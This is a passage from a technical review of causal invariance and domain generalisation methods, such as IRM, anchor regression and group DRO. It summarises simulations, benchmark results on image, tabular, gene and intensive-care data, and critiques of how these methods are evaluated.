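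The simulations therefore use noise that is far from Gaussian. In one of them, Y is twice its cause plus noise that clusters around −2 and 2, and a second predictor is an effect of Y. ERM had a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like the training data, but between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to the second predictor. With λ = 10⁶, the new method's error stayed at about 4.01 throughout, close to that of the causal predictor.

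A nonlinear simulation with a neural network was less successful. The largest error over three shifts fell from 5.01 with ERM to 2.30 with λ = 5,000, while the causal function would have had an error of about 1. Raising λ to 10,000 made the result worse, possibly because the network began fitting random variation in the penalty. There is no established way to choose λ from the data.

With several environments, we can compute the penalty within each one and average the results. The orthogonality condition is then unnecessary as long as every predictor except the causal one has a positive penalty in some environment. For linear predictors and Gaussian data with mean zero, the penalty in an environment is zero under the same condition as in IRMv1. The method therefore singles out X1 in the two-variable example, but not if A and B swap their values of t.

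The paper also used the RPE1 gene data and the 50 difficult test environments that Shen and colleagues selected. It varied the number of training interventions and used about 5,000 cells each time. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test environment, averaged over 20 random draws.

| Training interventions | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG plus new penalty |
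|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.784 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With no interventions or only one, the new penalty made a large difference. It gained almost nothing from further interventions, and with five or more, DRIG did better on its own. But the settings were chosen to give the lowest worst-case error on the test data, so these figures show what each method could achieve with ideal settings. With no interventions, the best λ was always the largest value tried, and an analyst with data only from the undisturbed cells could not have known to choose it.

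### Choosing with a few labelled cases from the target

A few labelled cases from the new environment can settle what the training data leave open. In the example at the start of this section, X1 alone has a risk of 1 in the new environment if X2 is a symptom and about 100 if it is a cause. A handful of patients would usually be enough to distinguish these two possibilities. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how many labelled cases are needed to choose a predictor this way. They seek a low risk in one particular target environment rather than protection against every possible future environment.

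One example is a causal graph for skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes one of the symptoms. Nobody knows whether the other symptom also changes. If it does, only the two causes form an invariant set. If it does not, the causes and that symptom together also form an invariant set, which predicts better.

In a linear version, Y is the sum of the causes X1 and X2 plus noise, and the symptoms X3 and X4 are each Y plus noise. All the noise variances are 1. Both causes and X3 shift by an amount t in the target, while X4 keeps its mechanism. Models fitted to plentiful source data then have these risks in the target:

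| Predictors | Risk in the target |
|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 1 |
| X1, X2 and X4 | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

For shifts below about 1.22, using all four variables is best, even though they are not an invariant set. Above that, using only the causes and the stable symptom is better.

Suppose only X1 differs between two source environments. Every set that contains X1 then looks invariant, so invariant causal prediction returns X1 alone. X1 is a direct cause, but it predicts poorly in the target because it doesn't account for the shift in X2, and its risk grows without limit as t increases. Kostin and colleagues instead keep all eight sets that pass the test as candidates and use the target cases to choose among them.

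Their procedure fits one model per candidate set to the source data and splits the labelled target cases in half. It fits a target-only model to the first half and discards every candidate too far from this model. If no candidates remain, it returns the target-only model. Otherwise it uses the second half to form a weighted average of the remaining candidates, giving more weight to those that predict well. It then discards the candidates far from this average, and repeats the averaging and discarding until no more candidates are removed.

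Let n_Q be the number of labelled target cases, d the number of predictors and K the number of candidates left after the first half. Excess risk is risk above that of the best linear predictor for the target. The procedure's excess risk is at most of order d/n_Q, the same order that least squares achieves on the target cases alone. With plenty of source data and a good candidate on the list, the procedure matches the best candidate once every other candidate's risk exceeds the best one's by more than a constant times log(K)/n_Q.

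Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target cases generally requires a gap of order √(log(K)/n_Q). For 8 candidates and 100 labelled cases, that is 0.14 instead of 0.02, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires n_Q to be at least of order d log d, so with hundreds of predictors, thousands of labelled cases may be needed.

The number of labelled cases needed must depend to some extent on the gap. If one candidate is nearly optimal and another has risk higher by Δ, their predictions typically differ by only about √Δ. Each labelled case then provides information of order Δ about which is better, so deciding takes about 1/Δ cases. Kostin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for two candidates. If n_Q is below a constant times 1/Δ, then for any algorithm there are distributions where its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability, even with unlimited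 source data. Whether longer lists require the factor log(K) is still open.

Large shifts make the choice easier. In linear models, the risk of a set that is not invariant typically grows with t², as does the gap between its risk and that of the invariant sets. The gap between two invariant sets stays the same. For example, the risk of the causes alone and the risk of the causes with the stable symptom differ by 1/2 at every shift. In simulations of the skin-cancer model with only four labelled cases, the procedure did worse than the best invariant set at medium shifts, especially with longer candidate lists. With eight cases, its risk was much lower. At large shifts, its risk was about 1/2 even when the list contained every subset of the four variables.

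Kostin and colleagues also used data from the light tunnel, a physical device with known causes. They trained on three environments with 10,000 observations each and tested on an intervention that caused a strong shift. The pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then the model using the variables returned by invariant causal prediction. Their procedure had a low error with few labelled cases, and it began to outperform picking the best candidate as n_Q grew.

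On the RPE1 data, the invariance test rejected every set of genes. Kostin and colleagues had to use all 512 subsets of the nine predictors as candidates, so this experiment tests their selection procedure but not the value of causal knowledge.

In a third experiment, 21 candidate models predicted the brightness of the tunnel's light source from photographs. They were linear models on features from CLIP, a pretrained image network, fitted with ERM, IRM or group DRO to different combinations of three environments. When trained on all three environments, the three methods gave very similar models with high errors in the target. The new procedure did about as well as the best candidate or the target-only model, whichever was better. Picking the candidate with the lowest target error sometimes did worse than ignoring the source data. These results are averages of only five runs. In all the experiments,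 Kostin and colleagues set the procedure's two cut-offs by a rule of thumb that may not satisfy the conditions of their theorem.

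## Do these methods predict better on real data?

In most tests on real data, IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO have predicted no better in new environments than carefully tuned ERM. Anchor regression has done slightly better on intensive care data. Researchers disagree about whether the weak results are due to the methods or the datasets, which may lack the kind of shift these methods protect against.

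The successes described earlier do not settle whether these methods predict better on real data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO improved predictions for the worst-performing of several known groups, not for a new environment. The yeast and RPE1 experiments did use new environments, but these came from deliberate interventions on single genes, and differences between hospitals or countries are rarely so isolated.

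### Image benchmarks and the choice of settings

Domain generalisation is the machine learning term for predicting well in new environments. Early papers used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings, which made their results hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best algorithms across the datasets.

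One model selection rule holds out some data from every training environment, and another leaves out whole training environments in turn. A third uses data from the test environment, which an analyst would not have in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

The two-variable example shows how much the rule for choosing IRMv1's penalty weight λ matters. On held-out cases from A and B, the average risk is 0.38 at λ = 0, 0.64 at λ = 10 and 0.95 at λ = 100, so we would choose λ = 0, which gives pooled ERM. With data from the test environment, we would choose a very large λ. A comparison that uses the first rule therefore discourages a strong penalty, but most analysts have to choose λ under the same conditions.

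*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* lists DomainBed results under that rule. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, average accuracy on the held-out collection was 78.5% for IRM, 77.5% for ERM and 76.7% for group DRO. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, IRM reached 83.5% and ERM 85.5%. IRM trailed ERM most on cartoons, where IRM reached 76.4% and ERM 80.8%.

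For Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in four locations, *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists accuracies of 53.0% for ERM, 52.4% for group DRO and 50.5% for IRM. It also reports a rerun of ERM that reached 48.6%. The two ERM results differ by 4.4 points, more than the 2.5 points separating the three methods, so small differences in such tables are weak evidence that one method is better.

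Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) introduced WILDS, a collection of datasets whose environments arise in practice, with software that standardises evaluation. One dataset, Camelyon17, contains tissue slides from several hospitals and is used to test tumour detection. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that making the learned features invariant on Camelyon17 made them less useful for unseen hospitals. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms instead failed because their features were invariant in the training environments but not in the test environment.

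Changing the training images worked better than invariance methods in one comparison. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* designed changes to suit each dataset, raising the best score from 75.3% to 90.5% on Camelyon17 and from 33.3% to 36.5% on iWildCam, a WILDS dataset of wildlife photographs. But the analyst has to know which features to alter, whereas invariance methods try to learn this from the environments.

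### Stronger pretrained networks

More recent comparisons start from networks such as CLIP, which was trained on a very large set of captioned images. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used such networks to extract features from the PACS images, then fitted a linear classifier to the pooled training environments. Average accuracy in the held-out style was 95.0% with a small version of CLIP and 98.6% with the largest. The older ERM result was 85.5%, so a better network raised accuracy by up to 13 points, while ERM and IRM had differed by only two points.

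The same paper proposes giving the classifier information about the environment, roughly the opposite of enforcing invariance. This improved on pooled ERM in most configurations, but only marginally for the largest networks.

High scores like these may not show that a method works in new environments, because CLIP was probably trained on many cartoons and sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises this problem and proposes harder tests. It also warns that forcing a pretrained network's features to be invariant could erase useful knowledge. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues ask whether newer methods are better or simply start from stronger networks.

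Some methods improve on ERM with the same network. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a strong version of CLIP averages 70.3% over five benchmarks without further training, 74.3% after training with ERM and 79.0% with the proposed method. That method merges several trained models instead of using an invariance penalty.

This fits a wider pattern. Ensembles, which combine several models or average one network's weights from different stages of training, have outperformed ERM by a large margin, while invariance methods have not done so consistently. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) suggest that a few environments are not enough to verify that a feature will stay invariant, and that an invariance penalty may make a model discard information it needs in a new environment. Ensembles tend to retain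 more of that information.

### Sixteen tabular tasks

Tabular data allow a more direct test, because the columns have names and people can judge which of them are causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, assembled 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner, then sorted the features into overlapping sets:

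- **Causal features** almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them.
- **Arguably causal features** include all the causal ones and others that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- **Anti-causal features** are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are racial groups and there are 25 features. Four are causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The 17 arguably causal features include these four and others such as diet and obesity, which can contribute to diabetes but may change after a diagnosis. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

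For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, group DRO and other methods, trying 50 combinations of settings per method. They chose the settings by validation accuracy in the training environments, then measured accuracy in held-out environments. They trained 42,000 models for the main results.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features did better than models restricted to the causal ones in all 16. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome.

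Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy between environments than models with only causal features. Models with only causal features had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, the drop with arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all features.

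Five tasks had anti-causal features, and these gave the most surprising results. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new ones. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks. Similarly, the symptom in the two-variable example adds to the information in X1 as long as its noise stays moderate.

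Nastl and Hardt could run IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods only on the eight tasks with at least two large training environments. In none of these tasks did any of the methods improve on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features. The accuracy of IRM in three tasks, and of risk extrapolation in four, was indistinguishable from that of a standard model trained on one of the two causal feature sets. This may be because the methods found similar features, or just because they predicted weakly. Invariant causal prediction returned variables in only one of six tasks.

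Group DRO did not change the overall result. However, Nastl and Hardt counted it among the standard methods and compared feature sets using the best of these methods, so the comparison does not show how well group DRO itself performed.

They also checked whether misclassified features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. A subset clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. Every subset that did so left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student answers correctly, so the exception doesn't support causal prediction.

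The strictest causal set was sometimes very small. In two intensive care tasks it contained five of 7,491 features, far too few to include all the causes of death or of a long stay. The arguably causal set, with 1,445 features, is a fairer test of causal prediction, and it did not beat the full set either.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that environments may often be reweighted versions of one another, in which case the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, as when one state has more old people than another but people with the same features have the same risk in both. If the relation between features and outcome changes, the best classifier in one environment may not be the best in another.

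### Are important causes missing?

The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes, and only if hidden confounders do not shift. If missing causes explain the poor results, adding features that carry information about those causes should improve accuracy and make the outcome more predictable across environments. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues examined this in *When Shift Happens* (2025) on eight of the same 16 tasks. In the food stamps task, for instance, the data do not record a state's economic policies, which may affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps.

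Their analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Two of the quantities matter most here. Write Φ for the learned features and E for the environment:

- Conditional informativeness, I(Φ; Y | E), is how much the features reveal about the outcome within an environment.
- Concept shift, I(Y; E | Φ), is how much the environment still reveals about the outcome once the features are known. It is zero if the features are invariant.

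Reddy and colleagues then used a "sign consistency" score to relate these quantities to accuracy. They moved from smaller to larger feature sets and counted how often a quantity changed in the helpful direction when accuracy improved. For concept shift, the score was between 0.89 and 0.94 for all five methods they tried. For conditional informativeness, it was 0.89 for XGBoost (a boosted-tree method), 0.78 for IRM, 0.75 for an ordinary neural network, 0.69 for group DRO and, according to the conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, 0.64 for V-REx.

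The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | New environments, causal features | New environments, arguably causal | New environments, all features | Training environments, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| Neural network with ERM | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

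In new environments, four of the five methods gained about 4 to 7 points of accuracy when they used the arguably causal features instead of the strictly causal ones, as the missing-causes explanation predicts. Using every feature then changed their accuracy little, lowering it slightly for three of them. The fifth method, IRM, gained only about 2 points at each step.

The gaps between methods are less informative because each figure is an average over five random choices of settings, without tuning. This puts methods that depend heavily on their settings at a disadvantage, so IRM's 65% partly reflects how easily poor settings hurt it rather than how well it can do.

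The estimates of concept shift are also doubtful. For seven of the eight datasets they are close to 2 bits, but the environment can provide at most 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome. Changes in a biased estimate may still have the right sign, but the sign consistency scores for concept shift are weak evidence.

Reddy and colleagues also argue that under hidden confounding, the terms for shifts between environments cancel out, leaving only informativeness within environments and the information the predictor fails to use. They conclude that a model should learn a separate relation for each environment. The cancellation does not hold in general. For example, if hospitals with more smokers also have sicker patients for some unrecorded reason, and smoking itself has almost no effect, then smoking can predict illness well in the pooled data but hardly at all within any hospital.

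Their simulation is more convincing evidence for the practical point. A hidden confounder has a different average in each environment, and a linear model fitted to the pooled data gets the direction of X's effect wrong. IRM, V-REx and group DRO behave similarly. Adding each environment's summary statistics for X corrects the direction, and adding a variable that tracks the confounder improves prediction further.

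Researchers can rarely test this explanation fully on real tabular data, because nobody knows which causes are missing. In the light tunnel, where the causes are known, Kostin and colleagues found that a model using the variables returned by invariant causal prediction did better than the pooled source model under a strong shift.

### Are the shifts too mild?

In the two-variable example, pooled ERM predicts better than X1 alone until the symptom's noise variance reaches 2.25. If shifts in real environments usually stay below such thresholds, using all the features is the right choice, and causal predictors should predict better only when a shift is unusually strong. Nastl and Hardt found this in simulated data, where causal features had the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift.

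Some real datasets do show signs of harmful shifts. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) studied eight large datasets on subjects such as delivery times, flight delays and bank fraud. Most of the test sets came from a later period than the training data. The researchers increased the number of training examples from 10,000 to as many as ten million while keeping the features and test data fixed.

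When the researchers chose settings using validation data that resembled the training data, adding training examples kept improving accuracy on similar cases. On several tasks, however, the extra examples made neural networks predict worse under the distribution shift. The decline was smaller for boosted trees. Using data closer to the test conditions to choose the settings and decide when to stop training mostly prevented the decline.

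A model that relies more and more on unstable features would produce this pattern, but noisy labels can also contribute to it. Rubachev and colleagues did not test invariance methods, so their results show that additional training data can hurt under real shifts but do not show that an invariance penalty would help. The results do suggest keeping the most recent or most unusual data for validation, which is a simpler precaution.

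### Do the benchmarks reward unstable features?

Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training data are also more accurate in a new environment, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". This is puzzling if unstable features are a serious problem, because a model that relies on them should gain accuracy on data like the training data and lose it in the new environment.

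The two-variable example can produce either pattern. Take the predictors with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.615 on the symptom:

| Weight on X2 | Average risk in A and B | Risk at t = 0.7 | Risk at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 25.25 |
| 0.615 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 38.02 |

A test at t = 0.7 preserves the training order and would favour pooled ERM, while a test at t = 100 reverses that order. The test at t = 0.7 cannot show the danger of relying on the symptom.

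Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks resemble the first test. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

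*OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes datasets such as VLCS and PACS, where the new environment mainly contains new kinds of images, from Colored MNIST, where the correlation between colour and label changes. A method designed for changing correlations has little to correct in VLCS and PACS, because the correlations there hardly change.

Another possible interpretation of the audit is that accuracy on the line is common because harmful correlations are rare in practice. If so, the benchmarks are realistic and ERM is a sensible default. To decide between these interpretations, we need evidence about the shifts themselves, not just about which method performs best.

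In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of standard benchmarks for subsets in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. They found coherent subsets that, according to the published abstract, sometimes make up more than half of the test data. For example, MIT EECS reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that models with better overall diagnoses from chest X-rays did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. Because the researchers searched specifically for failures, their results show that such failures exist but not how often a new hospital will have mainly patients of this kind.

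If poor benchmarks explain the negative results, invariance methods should outperform ERM on datasets where unstable correlations actually change. They often do when researchers build the change into the data, as in the text experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues. There is less evidence from natural shifts. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, combine an IRM-style penalty with a second set of features that captures what is specific to each environment and must be independent of the first set given the label. They report average accuracy similar to other methods and higher accuracy in the worst environment, on both synthetic and real data. Most benchmark tables emphasise average scores, which would miss that kind of gain.

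### Anchor regression in intensive care

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* is the largest favourable test of a causal method on medical data. It covers about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Six databases were the main sources of training data. The other three differ more. One comes from a children's hospital in China, one covers only patients with a suspected infection, and one has sparser records from hospitals around Chicago.

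The models used 100 to 200 features per task to predict four outcomes:

- the level of lactate in the blood, four hours ahead
- the level of creatinine, 24 hours ahead
- circulatory failure within eight hours
- acute kidney injury within 48 hours.

The researchers trained on five of the six main databases to test on the sixth, and on all six to test on any of the three unusual databases. They used the database label as the anchor. They fitted both linear models and boosted trees, although the worst-case guarantee does not cover the trees.

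The anchor penalty reduced the mean squared error of boosted trees that predicted creatinine by around 1% in four databases and around 3% in the children's hospital. Linear models improved by 1% to 3% in three databases. For kidney injury, the precision-recall score improved by around 4% in the children's hospital. Other combinations of outcome and database showed little or no improvement.

Percentages understate some of these gains. The researchers also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train a model as accurate as the imported one, and in the best cases the anchor penalty roughly doubled that number. By this measure, the penalty helped most where a hospital needed the fewest local patients to match the imported model, which fits the idea that anchor regression protects against large shifts.

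However, these are the gains possible with a good γ, and a hospital without local outcomes has to choose γ in advance. Choosing γ by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual databases. In linear models, increasing the ordinary regularisation penalty tenfold also reduced the best γ about tenfold, so knowing the likely size of a shift is not enough to set γ.

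The method was less sensitive to the choice of anchor. With diagnosis codes as the anchor instead of the database label, the penalty still improved predictions for some databases. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so earlier events influence them, which violates an assumption of the theory.

Local data soon become more useful than a robust imported model. A hospital with few patients does best using the imported model unchanged. With more patients, it can refit the model, for example by keeping the structure of the trees and updating the values they predict. Once it has enough patients, it does better training only on its own data.

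For five of the six main databases, the outside data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the database and outcome, and added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. These figures measure the value of the outside data as a whole, not of the anchor penalty. For the children's hospital, the outside data were worth only about 100 local patients when predicting lactate or creatinine, so even a small local dataset would help more than a better choice of γ.
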